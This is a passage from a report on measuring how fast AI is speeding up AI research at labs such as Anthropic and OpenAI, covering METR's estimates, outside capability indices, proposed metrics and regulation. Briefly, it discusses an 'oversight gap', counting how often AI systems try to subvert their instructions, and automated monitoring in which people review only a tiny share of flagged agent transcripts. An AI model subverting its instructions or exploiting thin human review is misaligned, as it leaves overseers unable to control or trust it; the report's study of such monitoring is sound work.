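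Anthropic also monitors whether AI has caused a sustained doubling of its rate of progress, and in September 2026 it had not found one. METR then examined the company from the inside until 29 October. According to Diario Popular's *Anthropic acelera casi al doble el desarrollo de sus modelos*, METR estimated that Anthropic's models were improving 1.9 times as fast as they had between March 2024 and October 2025, with a confidence interval of 1.5 to 2.8. METR attributed about 80% of the speed-up to AI. On those figures, AI alone would have made progress about 1.7 times as fast, with a range of 1.4 to 2.4, so Anthropic may or may not have passed its threshold already.

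This is also a rough check on *AI 2027*, in which AI doubles the fictional lab OpenBrain's algorithmic progress by about the end of 2026. *AI 2027* estimates that this would make total progress 1.5 times as fast. Anthropic seems to have been slightly ahead of OpenBrain, even though the forecasts behind the scenario had been moved later. But METR warned that its measure may exaggerate the gain because it uses tasks that are easy to check, and that progress before October 2025 may have been unusually slow.

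METR told readers they would have to trust METR's judgment more than usual because Anthropic had cut material from the published report. Still, the investigation was better than the earlier assessment. METR's *Updated Review of "Risks from automated R&D" section* (2026) explains that Anthropic judged the risk from automated research very low in February, largely based on a survey of 16 employees. METR agreed with the conclusion but found the evidence inadequate. Surveys do look unreliable here. In informal polls in October, some employees thought the latest model let them work up to 12 times as fast, which is hard to reconcile with the figure of 1.9.

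OpenAI announced in September 2026 that, by its own measurements, it had built an "automated research intern", meaning a system that can do well-defined tasks that would take a skilled researcher a few days, while people direct the work. Willison (2026) highlights a chart showing that the median OpenAI researcher's AI use cost close to nothing in February, about $150 a day in June and roughly $600 a day by late August. He guesses that the jump began when employees got access to the model later released as GPT-6 Astra. If he is right, outsiders with weekly spending figures could have spotted a powerful new internal model about a month before its release.

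### What outsiders can measure

Epoch AI's index of overall capability for the best released models has risen steadily by 14 points a year since September 2024. It shows no sign of the recent acceleration that METR found inside Anthropic. Both results may be right, since METR saw unreleased models and studied only one company. If a speed-up begins with unreleased models, a public index will show it late or never.

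METR has also tested AI research skill using a public contest to train a small language model as quickly as possible. The Decoder reports that people had made the training 33 times as fast in 82 steps, and that each further 1% took them about 16 hours of work. METR gave six AI models up to $10,000 each to improve on one of the records, but they made only small contributions. Anyone can repeat this test, though models might be much better at other kinds of AI research.

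Chan and colleagues propose 14 metrics because no single one is reliable. Some track how much research AI does, such as the number of human researchers or the share of spending that goes to computing instead of staff. Others concern the "oversight gap", the difference between how much checking the research needs and how much it gets. A lab could count how often its AI systems try to subvert their instructions, or list what each system may do without permission.

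According to Anthropic's figures, about 30,000 agents were working on its main internal platform at any given time in August. Automated monitoring flagged roughly 100,000 transcripts a week for a closer look, and people saw about 50 of them.

| Sign | Who measures it | Can outsiders check it? | How much warning it would give |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Share of research that Claude leads | Anthropic, using Claude | Not yet | Perhaps 2 to 12 months before Claude leads nearly everything |
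| Doubling of progress because of AI | Anthropic, and METR once | Only METR saw the full evidence | Little, because the speed-up has to happen first |
| Automated research intern | OpenAI | No | A year or more, if Altman is right about 2028 |
| Self-sustaining feedback | Cunningham and colleagues | The model, yes; much of the data comes from labs | Possibly years, but the estimates are very loose |
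| Chan and colleagues' metrics | Mostly labs | Staff numbers and computing, partly | Probably the most, if labs report regularly |
| Capability of released models | Epoch AI | Yes | Almost none for models that stay internal |

Chan and colleagues want governments to set up confidential reporting for the metrics that labs won't publish, possibly as industry-wide totals. Totals would protect trade secrets, but they could hide one lab pulling away from the rest, which is the case Cotra worries about most. An official who could order a halt would need figures for each company.

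No one is yet obliged to act on any of these numbers. *Comprehension Audits to Mitigate Risks from Automated AI Research* (2026) points out that neither Anthropic nor OpenAI has said what values of its automation metrics would trigger limits, and that Chan and colleagues don't offer a clear cut-off either. Field and colleagues' interviewees were divided over whether regulators should draw red lines, although almost all favoured more transparency. Regular reports would shorten the detection lag, but if nobody has agreed beforehand what reading is too high, officials will have to argue about it after the research has sped up.
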